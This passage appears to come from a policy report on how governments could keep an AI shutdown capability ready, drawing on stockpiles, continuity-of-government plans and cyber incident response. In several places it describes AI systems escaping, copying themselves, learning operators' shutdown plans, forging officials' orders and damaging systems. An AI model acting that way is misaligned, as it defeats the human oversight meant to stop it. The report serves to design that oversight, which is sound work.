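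The vaccine had an advantage because only the government would buy it. Officials could assume that hospitals would find their own respirators, but not that they would keep vaccines for a disease that no longer existed. The manufacturers also depended on the government's orders, whereas Covidien had better uses for its engineers. Congress had created a programme, Project BioShield, specifically to pay for new products like this. Smallpox has also not changed, so a vaccine that worked in the 1970s should still work today.

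Despite this success, the government let about 20 million doses of a newer smallpox vaccine expire before 2022, when it needed them against mpox, a related disease. No one has had to vaccinate the country against a smallpox attack either, so the record shows that officials can store a vaccine for decades, but not that they could deliver it in time.

### Rebuilding since Covid-19

GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that Covid-19 relief funds had substantially increased the supplies in the American stockpile, though gaps remained. These were again one-time funds, and the goods they bought will expire like the respirators of 2009. GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Coordination Challenges* (2024) describes coordination problems that had outlasted the pandemic. In August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which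 manufacturers can adapt to a new virus faster than most older types. The cut may lengthen the lead time for the next vaccine, though it did not reduce existing stocks.

Britain has changed the design of its pandemic stockpile more than the way it maintains it. England now plans for five ways a disease can spread and keeps its equipment in several warehouses instead of the single one that a health official called "effectively a deep-freeze". But stocks in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were below target in December 2024 and still short in September 2025. The health department has not committed to replacing goods that are within three months of expiry, and in April 2025 gloves were taking a year to arrive after officials ordered them.

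In March 2026 the government published a new strategy with around £1 billion for health protection. According to UK government documents, any later money depends on future spending reviews, and some of the improvements may not arrive until 2030. The strategy drew on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal with thousands of participants that ended in November 2025. The UK government (2026) does not plan to publish the full report until winter 2026, a year or more after the exercise ended. Hallett had recommended publishing such reports within three months.

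### Masks and switches

Most of a shutdown capability would decay faster than a medical stockpile, because a list of an AI agent's credentials can be out of date within a day, while a respirator lasts about five years in a warehouse. This decay would also be harder to notice, because a password list has no printed expiry date. In the invented example, a shutdown had a 50% chance of working, and the capability was worth its cost as long as that chance was at least about 23%. If neglect made the capability lose readiness in the same proportion as England's masks did, the chance would fall to 17%. The government would then be paying $700 million a year for $510 million of protection, probably without knowing it.

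The threat from AI also changes faster. The same respirator protects against both influenza and Covid-19, and British planners mainly misjudged how much to buy, for whom, and what else they would need. People preparing for an AI emergency could make a more basic mistake, such as building controls for commercial models when the danger comes from a company's own tests. A capable AI agent might also learn how its operators plan to stop it, which a virus cannot do. Both differences favour spending on general preparations, such as authority to turn off machines and people who know how to do it, before equipment designed for a particular model.

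In other ways an AI emergency might be easier. Governments paid so much in 2020 because they were competing for goods that factories could not produce fast enough. A company can revoke a password without buying scarce goods, and Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving an order it had not expected. The expense of buying late is therefore weak evidence for building software controls early, but better evidence for building chip controls early, because those depend on factories and could take years to spread.

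The pandemic cases may also exaggerate how often preparedness fails, because investigators look hardest at programmes whose weaknesses were exposed by a disaster. The cases show several ways preparedness programmes can decay, but not what share of them do.

Britain's new strategy calls for "dynamic" stockpiling, in which hospitals use the stored equipment in their daily work and the government replaces it, so that little of it expires. AI companies could do something similar by stopping dangerous agents with the same tools and staff that they use every week to block stolen accounts and faulty software. Those controls would get regular use without a special budget. Shutting down a whole data centre is too disruptive to do routinely, so preparing for that would still depend on drills, which need continued funding.

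## The record of continuity-of-government planning

A shutdown law has to name somebody who can give the order, and that person may be dead, asleep or out of contact when the emergency comes. Governments have worked on this problem since the start of the nuclear age through continuity-of-government plans, which are plans to keep lawful authority working if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts them off. These plans include a succession list that settles who takes over, alternate sites where those people can work, and delegated powers that let subordinates make certain decisions when they cannot reach a superior. Governments test the plans in regular exercises.

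The United States has the best-known programme, although much of it is still secret. It has lasted more than 70 years. In that time, one administration concluded that the danger had passed, and the next needed the plans.

### Cold War bunkers

During the 1950s the government built underground command posts at Mount Weather in Virginia and Raven Rock in Pennsylvania. In 1955 President Eisenhower led 15,000 officials to secret camps outside Washington for a national drill, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation. He doubted that people would be as orderly in a real war. "We must not assume that we are going to handle these problems with calmness," he told his cabinet, as Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints* reports.

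Government lawyers also drafted Presidential Emergency Action Documents, which are orders, proclamations and messages that a president can sign as soon as a particular emergency occurs. Having a draft ready saves days of legal work, though a court might later reject it.

The War Zone's *Raven Rock Author Tells Us How Our Government Plans* describes a bunker built for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. Construction began in the late 1950s, when Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach Washington, so members might have had time to travel the 250 miles. Missiles soon cut the warning time to about half an hour. After that the bunker was useful only if a crisis built up slowly, but officials kept it ready for another three decades. The government closed it after the Washington Post revealed it in 1992. Few members of Congress had known it existed, so hardly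 anyone outside the programme could have asked whether it still made sense.

### A president nobody would recognise

In 1982 President Reagan secretly set up a much more ambitious programme. *The Armageddon Plan* (Mann, 2004) describes three teams, each with 40 to 60 officials, a cabinet member ready to become president and an experienced chief of staff. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then running a drug company, both led teams. In an exercise, a team left Washington in the middle of the night, practised governing from a remote site for three or four days, then handed over to the next team as if a missile were about to destroy it.

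Planners had to work out how a cabinet member who became president could prove that he was genuine. Few foreign leaders or military officers would have recognised John Block, the agriculture secretary, for example. One idea was for the new president to order an American submarine to surface, because only somebody in control of the armed forces could do that.

The planners also decided not to reconvene Congress after an attack. They thought that it would take too long and that a newly elected Speaker of the House might have a better claim to the presidency than their own candidate. Reagan could have asked Congress to change the law of succession, but he relied on a secret order instead.

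The programme's managers struggled to keep even simple things up to date. When Richard Clarke of the State Department arrived at the department's building inside Mount Weather for an exercise, he found a phone book from the time of Christian Herter, secretary of state until 1961. The book must have been at least 20 years old, and replacing it would have cost almost nothing. The story appears in an account that CNDP, an Indian anti-nuclear coalition, reposted.

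### The cut of 1994

In April 1994 the Pentagon decided to shelve its part of the work after 11 years and $8 billion, according to the Roanoke Times' *Doomsday Plan Dead* (1994). The project was meant to create a chain of command that could survive six months of nuclear war. With the Soviet Union gone, few officials thought such a war plausible.

Under the first President Bush, the continuity-of-government exercises turned to a scenario in which terrorists killed the president and vice president with a nuclear weapon. Mann reports that the Clinton administration judged this scenario far-fetched and abandoned the programme. Officials were right that the Soviet threat had faded, but they gave up practice that would have been useful against other threats too.

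Some continuity planning survived the cut. Mount Weather stayed open, and in 1998 President Clinton ordered departments to renew their plans. It is unclear how much the abandoned programme would have helped in 2001, because its expensive equipment reportedly malfunctioned and it had concentrated on replacing dead leaders. When the attack came, the president was alive, and the problem was getting his orders to the people who had to carry them out.

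### The morning of 11 September 2001

By 2001 Cheney was vice president and Rumsfeld defence secretary. Clarke, then the White House counterterrorism chief, said in ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004) that officials activated the entire continuity programme on the morning of the attacks. They told every federal agency to staff a headquarters outside Washington. Cheney went to the shelter under the White House, and officials moved the Speaker and several cabinet members to safe sites.

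Rumsfeld stayed at the Pentagon and sent his deputy to Raven Rock. A review in Valley News of Garrett Graff's history of the bunkers uses this to illustrate a problem with continuity plans, which require leaders to leave just when they are most needed at work. Staying also had a drawback, since Rumsfeld helped with the rescue in the Pentagon's parking lot and for a time the president could not reach him.

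Communications were poor even between people in the right places. The line between the president and the White House shelter kept cutting out. Operators had trouble finding secure phone numbers for the civil aviation officials they needed on the military's conference call, and the official who eventually joined had no responsibility for hijackings.

The 9/11 Commission (2004) traced one order minute by minute. The military wanted to know whether fighter pilots could shoot down United 93, a hijacked airliner that seemed to be approaching Washington.

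| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back |
| 10:10 | Pilots over Washington hear that they may not shoot |
| 10:10–10:15 | Cheney, unaware of the crash, authorises fighters to engage the plane |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls President Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | A general sends the order by instant message to the air defence sector directing the pilots |
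| 10:39 | Cheney tells Rumsfeld that the pilots have the order, but they do not |
| 10:42 | National Guard pilots begin taking off from another base with permission to shoot, outside the military chain of command |

The order took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector. By the commission's estimate, United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had not crashed. The officers who received the order had no particular doubt that it was genuine, but they did not pass it on because they were unsure what it meant or how the pilots should act on it. The pilots were therefore told only to identify suspicious aircraft.

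Meanwhile the National Guard pilots were circling the same city as the other armed aircraft, but under different rules that gave them almost complete freedom to shoot. Their commander had got his instructions from a Secret Service agent who had a phone at each ear, one connected to a colleague at the White House. Neither the president nor the vice president knew that these fighters had taken off.

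Faster communication could also have done harm. At about 10:30, Cheney repeated the order because of an aircraft a few miles away. It turned out to be a medical helicopter. A pilot who received and obeyed that order without checking the target could have killed the people on board.

This is the only known activation of the full programme, and it was an easy test of succession because the president survived and the attacks were over within two hours. Clarke's account does not show how well the alternate headquarters worked. The 9/11 Commission investigated the continuity plans only where it needed them to follow what key officials did. Its findings are good evidence of what happens to an unfamiliar order in an unprepared organisation, but little evidence of whether a successor could have taken control of a government whose leaders had died. One country's experience also cannot show how a state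 with a different constitution would cope.

### Twelve hours to reopen

In May 2007 President George W. Bush issued a continuity directive. It required departments to write down in advance who would succeed whom and who could use which powers. Departments had to be able to work from an alternate site within 12 hours of activating their plans and continue there for up to 30 days. They also had to hold tests every year. Departments across the government rehearsed the move in a yearly exercise called Eagle Horizon. President Obama replaced the directive in 2016 but kept the basic approach.

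Resuming pension payments within twelve hours may be soon enough, but an AI agent could copy itself to other machines long before then. Officials with shutdown powers would need deputies who already had the evidence and contact details and could act from wherever they were. This would cost much less than a bunker, though someone would have to keep the contact details up to date.

### The gap that Congress left open

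The Constitution requires voters to elect every member of the House of Representatives, so the House cannot replace dead members from a list, as the executive branch can with its officials. A special election can take months, whereas most states let their governor appoint a temporary senator. Ornstein (2026), in *25 Year Later, We Still Haven’t Dealt with the Continuity Gaps*, points out that United 93 took off late and might otherwise have hit the Capitol while many members were there.

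Ornstein, a political scientist, helped found the Continuity of Government Commission in 2002. In June 2003 it unanimously recommended a constitutional amendment to allow emergency appointments to the House, according to its report *The Continuity of the Presidency*. The House rejected a similar amendment by 353 votes to 63 in June 2004, less than three years after the September 11 attacks.

In 2005 Congress adopted two weaker measures. One is a law that requires states to hold special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats fall vacant. The other is a House rule that allows a "provisional quorum" when too many members are missing or incapacitated to form a normal one. Without this rule, if 300 of the 435 members were alive but in hospital, the other 135 would fall short of the 218 needed for a quorum and could not do business.

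Other changes have had some use. *Continuity of Congress* (Petersen, 2024) reports that the House has used its power to call an emergency recess seven times, most recently on 6 January 2021, when a mob attacked the Capitol. Speakers must also leave a list of temporary replacements, which the House has used once, in 2023, after members voted out their Speaker in a political dispute. In each Congress from 2005 to 2023, the House passed a measure to let both chambers meet outside Washington, but the Senate took no action.

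The election law may not work. GAO's *Elections* (2024) surveyed the officials who would carry it out, and 19 of the 33 who replied had not known it existed. Only nine states had matching laws. The law gives parties ten days to choose candidates, and an official in a state that votes by mail said that printing and posting ballots could then take 45 days. The total would be 55 days, six more than the law allows. Officials also worried that printers could not serve many states at once. Britain's suppliers of protective equipment failed in a similar way when every country was ordering from them.

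The commission, revived during the Covid-19 pandemic, repeated its advice in 2022. *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress* (Shalala, 2022) called for an amendment that would fill mass vacancies immediately with temporary members. In 2024 Representative Derek Kilmer proposed that each member name at least five possible successors and that the governor choose one of them within ten days of the member's death. Neither proposal has passed.

 

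A constitutional amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states. Members have proposed more than 40 on this subject since 1945, according to Roll Call's *‘Eye-opening, to say the least’* (2024), and none has got far. Members also disagree about the remedy. In *Written Statement*, Rogers (2022), who helped draft the 2005 measures, argues for elections even after a catastrophe, warning that an appointed president, Senate and House might otherwise make the country's most important decisions together.

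Supporters of appointments reply that the present rules could produce a worse result. The House counts a majority of its living members as a quorum. If an attack killed 400 of the 435 members, 18 of the 35 survivors could conduct business for the whole country until the elections. Brian Baird, a former congressman who sponsored the 2004 amendment, calls the provisional quorum "totally unconstitutional" in Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026). The weak measures probably also make a stronger one less likely, because members who believe a plan exists feel less pressure to write another.

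Legislators could likewise agree that officials need some way to stop a dangerous AI system but disagree about who should have that power, pass a law that few people know how to carry out, and move on. Rogers recounts that in 2004 the constitutional scholar Walter Dellinger told House members they were acting behind a "veil of ignorance", since nobody yet knew which party a continuity rule would help. A shutdown law is similarly easier to write fairly before anyone knows which company will receive the first order.

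### Deputies and genuine orders

If staff can reach an official and each of two deputies within ten minutes 80% of the time, they have a 99.2% chance of reaching at least one of the three in that time, provided the absences are unrelated. But one attack or network failure could cut off all three if they work in the same building. Presidential succession has this weakness, because everyone in line is based in Washington. Ornstein's commission proposed adding people who live elsewhere, with the Senate's approval.

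A plan for using the American AI bill should specify who acts if staff cannot reach the Secretary of Homeland Security, and what the Secretary does if an official who must be consulted does not answer.

More deputies also means more people who could give a mistaken order. Delegating reversible steps widely and keeping drastic ones for a few people can limit the damage. PBS's *Day of Horror* records that on 11 September, officers launched the first fighters on the understanding that they would "get permission later". That was sensible because a fighter can return to base. Similarly, an engineer on call could pause an agent without asking anyone, and a deputy could suspend a model for a day, but only a senior official could order a whole data centre to shut down.

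Britain has a more extreme form of delegation. Each prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of its nuclear submarines, who open them only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. An AI shutdown order could work in a similar way, taking effect if data-centre operators lose contact with officials during a declared emergency. The condition would have to be hard to fake, because otherwise a rogue system could trigger the shutdown by cutting a few phone lines.

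Forgery is a bigger problem with AI than it was with hijacked planes. A capable system might imitate an official's voice, either to shut down a competitor or to cancel a genuine order. Staff could call the official back on a number they already have and ask for a code that changes regularly. They should check an order to restart at least as carefully as an order to stop. The officers who held back the message in 2001 would have needed an order whose wording they had practised carrying out, rather than these checks.

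### What secrecy protects

Secrecy can shield a plan from budget cuts because a secret programme has fewer opponents. California stopped paying $1.7 million a year for its mobile hospitals, which anyone could find in the state budget, while the Pentagon spent more than 400 times as much each year on a project that most legislators had never heard of. The comparison is weak because the two programmes had such different purposes, and secrecy did not save the Pentagon's project once its own officials lost interest.

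Fewer people can correct a plan when it is secret. The Pentagon's project combined more than 20 secret programmes, and Bruce Blair, a former nuclear officer, told reporters that "no one knew what anyone else was doing". Planners decided against including the governors of Virginia and Maryland because the governors lacked security clearances. The public learned of allegations of wasted money and faulty equipment from a CNN investigation in 1991, not from an audit.

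Critics' deeper objection is that secret emergency powers expand beyond their original purpose. Mann calls the Reagan exercises "extra-constitutional" because they set aside the law of succession and left Congress out. Officials first wrote the Presidential Emergency Action Documents for a nuclear attack and later extended them to other emergencies. The government has never declassified one, so the public cannot judge whether the newer uses are justified.

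Defenders of the programme answer that a nuclear war would leave no time for ordinary procedure, and that the Soviet Union could have used a published plan to find and kill the people named in it. They can add that nobody has used these plans to displace an elected government, and that the president kept his authority on 11 September. This is a good argument for hiding names and locations, but it does not explain why Reagan could not have asked Congress for a public law setting out who might become president, like the one it passed in 1947.

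Oversight remained difficult after 2001. In 2007 the White House refused to show the secret parts of its new directive to Peter DeFazio, a member of the House Homeland Security Committee.

Some details of AI shutdown plans should stay secret, because a dangerous system might read anything its operators publish. These include authentication codes, the exact signs that monitors look for and the home addresses of staff on call. Knowing which official may order a shutdown, on what grounds and for how long would give a rogue system little help, and companies need that information to recognise a lawful order. Cleared legislators and auditors could examine the rest, including how long the last drill took and whether the contact list was current.

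## The record of national cyber incident response

The United States has activated its full continuity programme only once, but its cyber responders deal with real attacks all the time, so their record can show whether constant use keeps a preparedness programme from decaying. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which does similar work, counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, or about four a week.

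Countries that take cyberattacks seriously tend to have a standing agency, a written plan, a requirement that companies report attacks, legal protection for sharing information, regular exercises and a way to review serious incidents. The United States created all of these, but most have weakened or stalled since January 2025.

### Who does what in a cyberattack

In the United States, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan divides the work of responding to an attack. The FBI investigates the attackers and tries to stop them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, gives the victim technical help. Intelligence officials analyse the threat, and the victim repairs its own systems.

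In *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Matthews describes the severity scale in the revised draft of the plan. It runs from zero, an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to five, an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The officials in the European AI exercises lost time because they had no agreed threshold of this kind. Level five can apply before any harm is done, whereas the House's AI bill would make the Secretary wait until an incident had occurred. But the scale only helps officials decide how much effort to put into a response, and does not let them shut anything down.

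The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a narrow power to order civilian federal agencies to disconnect equipment, and has used it at short notice. On the evening of Sunday 13 December 2020, after Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in software from the company SolarWinds, CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products by noon on Monday. In January 2024 it gave them 48 hours to disconnect remote-access devices made by Ivanti, and required them to reset and update the devices before using them again. A government could start with a similar power over the AI agents in its own departments. This would raise few of the objections that orders to private companies would, and officials would learn how to issue a shutdown order and check that people had obeyed it.

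### How Colonial Pipeline stopped and restarted

Private operators decide for themselves whether to shut down. The best-known case is Colonial Pipeline, whose 5,500 miles of pipe carry about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Criminals log in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password |
| 7 May, shortly before 5 am | An employee finds a ransom note on the business network |
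| 7 May, 5:55 am | Controllers begin to stop the pipeline |
| 7 May, 6:10 am | The whole pipeline has stopped |
| 8 May | Colonial pays a ransom of about $4.4 million |
| 12 May, 5 pm | Colonial begins to restart the pipeline |
| 15 May | Normal deliveries resume |

The criminals had locked files on the business network. Investigators later found no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but nobody knew that at 5 am. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told senators that a control-room supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down to keep the attack from spreading. CNN reported that the company was also worried about billing customers, because the attack had disabled its billing system.

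Stopping the pipeline took 15 minutes, but restarting it took more than five days. Staff had to check it for damage and make sure the attackers had gone. The company had paid for a decryption tool, but it was so slow that staff relied largely on the company's own backups. In the meantime, they ran a few sections of the pipeline by hand.

The pipeline normally carried 2.5 million barrels a day, so it would have carried almost 14 million barrels during the shutdown. Most of this fuel eventually arrived, but thousands of petrol stations ran out in the meantime, partly because frightened drivers filled up early. *The Effect of the Colonial Pipeline Shutdown on Gasoline Prices* (Tsvetanov and Slaria, 2021) compares affected areas with others and estimates that the shutdown raised prices by about four cents a gallon. That is surprisingly little, but the estimate excludes the time people spent queuing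 and the journeys they gave up.

Colonial had stopped individual lines before, for leaks and storms, but in 57 years it had never shut down the whole system. Its controllers could use what they knew about stopping one line to stop them all, but restarting everything at once with damaged computers was a different task. The federal pipeline regulator had inspected Colonial's control-room procedures in 2020, and in 2022 it proposed a fine of nearly $1 million. It alleged, among other things, that the company had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the disruption.

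For AI systems, the restart may also be the step people practise least. Developers routinely withdraw old models and block accounts, but they may never have had to restore a leading model after an attack while hospitals waited for it. Preparing for a restart, like spending on resilience, would let people order a shutdown on weaker evidence.

### Reporting and sharing information

Colonial Pipeline called the FBI the morning it was attacked but did not contact CISA, which learned of the attack from the FBI. Ten months later, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

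The law does not bind anyone until CISA issues detailed rules. In 2024 it proposed rules covering about 316,000 organisations, but it missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. Poireault (2026), in *US*, found that key details were still uncertain in late September 2026. The next day, Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted the national cyber director as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rules to existing requirements.

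The Department of Homeland Security had spent more than four years on a reporting rule, and the House's AI bill would give the department 90 days to write a rule on shutdown controls. The AI rule might be quicker to write because it would apply to far fewer companies, but 90 days still looks optimistic. Estimates of the lead time for a shutdown capability should include the time between passing a law and being able to use it.

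The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats with each other and the government. It was written to expire after ten years and lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress restored it about six weeks later, but it has since lapsed again. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, says "a handful".

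The Trump administration has asked Congress for a multi-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. Banks and utilities want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who also blocked the Senate's AI bill. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. A temporary measure keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026, and a House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend it again. Business groups are campaigning to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

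This shows the risk of putting a sunset clause in a shutdown law. An expiry date gives one determined senator leverage, even over a law that the president and most of the affected industries want to keep. If a temporary law protected AI companies when they warned each other about an escaped agent, their lawyers might tell them to stop sharing warnings while Congress argued over renewal. Congress could make that protection permanent, along with the duty to maintain shutdown controls.

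### A plan that stayed in draft

Officials presented a first version of the national plan in 2009 and tested it the following year in Cyber Storm III, one of a series of national exercises. They finished it only after President Obama had ordered a review in July 2016, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The plan took about seven years, although writing one needs no new technology and little money. Officials presumably spent the time getting departments to agree on who would lead.

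The plan then went out of date quickly, because Congress created CISA in 2018. In its *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), CISA promised an approved and published update by the end of 2024. That December it instead published a draft, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), with a notice that it did not represent the government's final position. The consultation on the draft closed on 14 February 2025. Matthews still called it a draft in an article that followed a wave of attacks and outages in November 2026.

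The old plan may do less harm in cybersecurity than it would elsewhere, because people at CISA and the FBI work together often enough to know whom to call, whatever the plan says. A new AI response team would not have that experience, so it would depend much more on its written plan being right.

The Cyber Storm exercises let people who do not normally work together practice responding to a cyberattack. The Department of Homeland Security has run them roughly every two years since 2006, and the ninth, in April 2024, drew more than 2,000 participants from government and industry. Participants work from their own offices for several days, receiving messages about an invented attack and responding as they would to a real one. This tests communication better than a two-hour discussion around a table, but participants do not disconnect real systems.

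### The board that stopped in the middle

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to investigate major incidents and recommend improvements. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, compares it loosely to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its best-known report, in April 2024, found that Chinese hackers had read senior American officials' email because of avoidable mistakes at Microsoft. The report called the company's security culture inadequate, which few government employees would have been free to say about such an important supplier.

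In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The stated reasons were to end the misuse of resources and concentrate on national security, according to Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025). The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked operation that had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*. More than four months later, the Office of Sen. Warner (2025) was still asking the department, by letter, to bring the board back.

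One memorandum was enough to abolish the board because it had been created by executive order. Congress is now considering replacements that would be harder to abolish. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). A bipartisan bill from November would create a joint review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

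Without such a board, outsiders have had to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of the AI escapes of 2026. An independent investigator could have checked OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the break-in a day earlier.

### Losing a third of the staff

CISA shrank from about 3,300 employees to 2,200 after Donald Trump returned to office, as Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026) reports. Some lost their jobs and others left voluntarily. Its budget has fallen too:

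| Budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| At the start of Trump's second term | About $3 billion |
| Congress's bill for 2026 | $2.6 billion |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | $2.4 billion |
| White House request for 2027 | Slightly more than $2 billion |

The White House request would remove about 870 more posts from CISA. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* reports that the proposed budget cut is $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another, probably because they use different baselines.

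Before these cuts, CISA and the FBI were helping utilities in at least 12 states deal with attacks that some officials suspected Iran of directing. The cuts were part of a wider effort to shrink the federal workforce, but CISA had also made political enemies. Trump fired its first director for rejecting his claim that the 2020 election was stolen, and Republicans accused the agency of censoring conservatives by reporting misinformation to social media companies. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations in 2023, which is less than 0.1% of a $3 billion budget.

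An AI response team could lose support in the same way if its parent agency took on a disputed task, such as judging whether models were politically biased. A separate team with a narrow job would attract less opposition, but might have too little to do.

CISA's staff has been cut faster than it has been replaced. In March 2026 the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people. Six months later, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, has said that CISA may need around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year or longer. That timetable starts when the Senate confirms a new director, according to the letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). In November, Starks's *Could Nick Andersen's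 leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (2026) reported that no nominee was in sight and that Andersen's time limit as acting director was running out. A government that expects to hire an AI shutdown team after a warning should therefore allow at least a year, unless it can borrow people who already have clearances.

The effect of the cuts on security is much harder to determine. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that industry leaders and local officials had complained to a senator of slower and weaker support. But the lawmakers who wrote to GAO acknowledged that "little is known" about the effects, and nobody has shown that a particular attack did more damage because CISA had fewer people. The lawmakers were Democrats criticising a Republican administration, though CISA's hiring plans suggest that it too thought the losses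 had gone too far.

### When CISA shut down its own system

CISA had its own security incident in May 2026. A contractor had put internal passwords and access keys in a public folder on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They stayed there for almost six months, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site run by the reporter who told the agency about them.

CISA removed the folder from public view, took its software development environment offline and reset the associated passwords. Before turning the system back on, it replaced every password and key in all the environments the contractor administered, including those that had not leaked. The leaked credentials had not been used outside CISA's environments, and no customer data had leaked. The shutdown was an easy decision because it mainly affected the agency's own developers.

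CISA found weaknesses in its own response that would matter more in an AI emergency. It replaced its cryptographic keys more slowly than it had expected because so many systems were connected. Companies that plan to stop an AI agent by revoking its credentials should find out beforehand how long that takes, since an estimate of "minutes" may apply only to a single account. The security researcher who found the leak struggled to report it, and tried the contractor and a reporting system meant for other problems before going to the press. An AI company's employee trying to report a danger could have the same trouble, which is a good argument for the hotline that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024.

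CISA also had no playbook, or step-by-step procedure, for this kind of leak and had to write one early in the response, although it had published *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) for other agencies. Its staff were very familiar with cyberattacks in general but had not prepared for this type.

### Do exercises reduce the damage?

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* found that breaches cost an average of $3.26 million at organisations with a response team and a regularly tested plan, and $5.92 million at those with neither. IBM sells security services, and the comparison does not show that testing caused the difference. A company that tests its plan probably also has better backups, more staff and more careful managers, any of which could lower the cost.

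The bias can also run the other way. In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), Woods and Böhme reviewed studies of security measures and showed how simple comparisons can make security spending look harmful. A bank attracts more attackers than a bakery, so it spends more on security and still has more break-ins. The results look more plausible when researchers account for how exposed each organisation is, which few surveys of response plans do well.

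Random assignment avoids the problem, and researchers have used it to study a different kind of training. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent fake scam emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who had received training had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than those who had not. The result shows that widespread, respectable training can be nearly ineffective, but it does not show that drills are useless, because recognising a scam and stopping an attack in progress are different skills.

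Health services have studied emergency exercises for longer. A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues, *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, found that exercises improved participants' knowledge and confidence and exposed gaps in plans. It found much weaker evidence that they improved responses to real emergencies. Confidence is also an unreliable measure of an exercise's value, because a bad exercise could increase it.

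*Train as you fight* (2026), an opinion article by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because plans and checklists are not enough. This is plausible and fits the Colonial case, but the article offers practitioners' advice and does not test whether exercises work.

CISA could run a better test if more organisations wanted its help with an exercise than it could serve. It could choose among them at random, then compare later incidents at the organisations it helped and those it didn't. The study would have to be large, because with 400 organisations and a 5% yearly chance of a serious attack, each half would have only about ten attacks a year, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Researchers would get results sooner by simulating an attack several months after the training and timing how long each organisation took to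 stop it. For now, there is good evidence that exercises find faults, but much less that they reduce losses.

### What frequent use can keep ready

There is better evidence that people lose skills they do not use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined earlier experiments and found that average performance fell by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person dropped to about the 8th percentile of scores just after training. Performance fell more on tasks that depended on thinking and accuracy than on physical ones. Stopping AI agents also depends on thinking and accuracy, though the experiments did not test engineers doing it.

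If, for example, an AI emergency had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, an engineer who stayed in the job for three years would have about a 1.5% chance of seeing one. Nearly everyone on a team that handled only such emergencies would leave without ever responding to one. An engineer who also dealt with one misbehaving agent or stolen account a week would handle about 150 real incidents in those three years.

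Like dynamic stockpiling, the record of cyber incident response supports giving responsibility for AI emergencies to people who already handle common emergencies. Governments could, for example, add AI specialists to CISA or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, where they would get regular practice in reading alerts, revoking credentials and persuading managers to turn systems off.

Experience with cyber incidents could also teach the wrong habits. Cyber responders usually try to get a system working again quickly, because an outage hurts the people they are helping. OpenAI's staff did much the same in July, when they repaired a damaged system and restarted the models that had damaged it. In an ordinary cyber incident, the attacker may return through a weakness that wasn't fixed, but the system being restored is not usually the attacker. A team that handled AI incidents would need a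 separate rule for restarts, as well as drills in which recovering quickly is a mistake.

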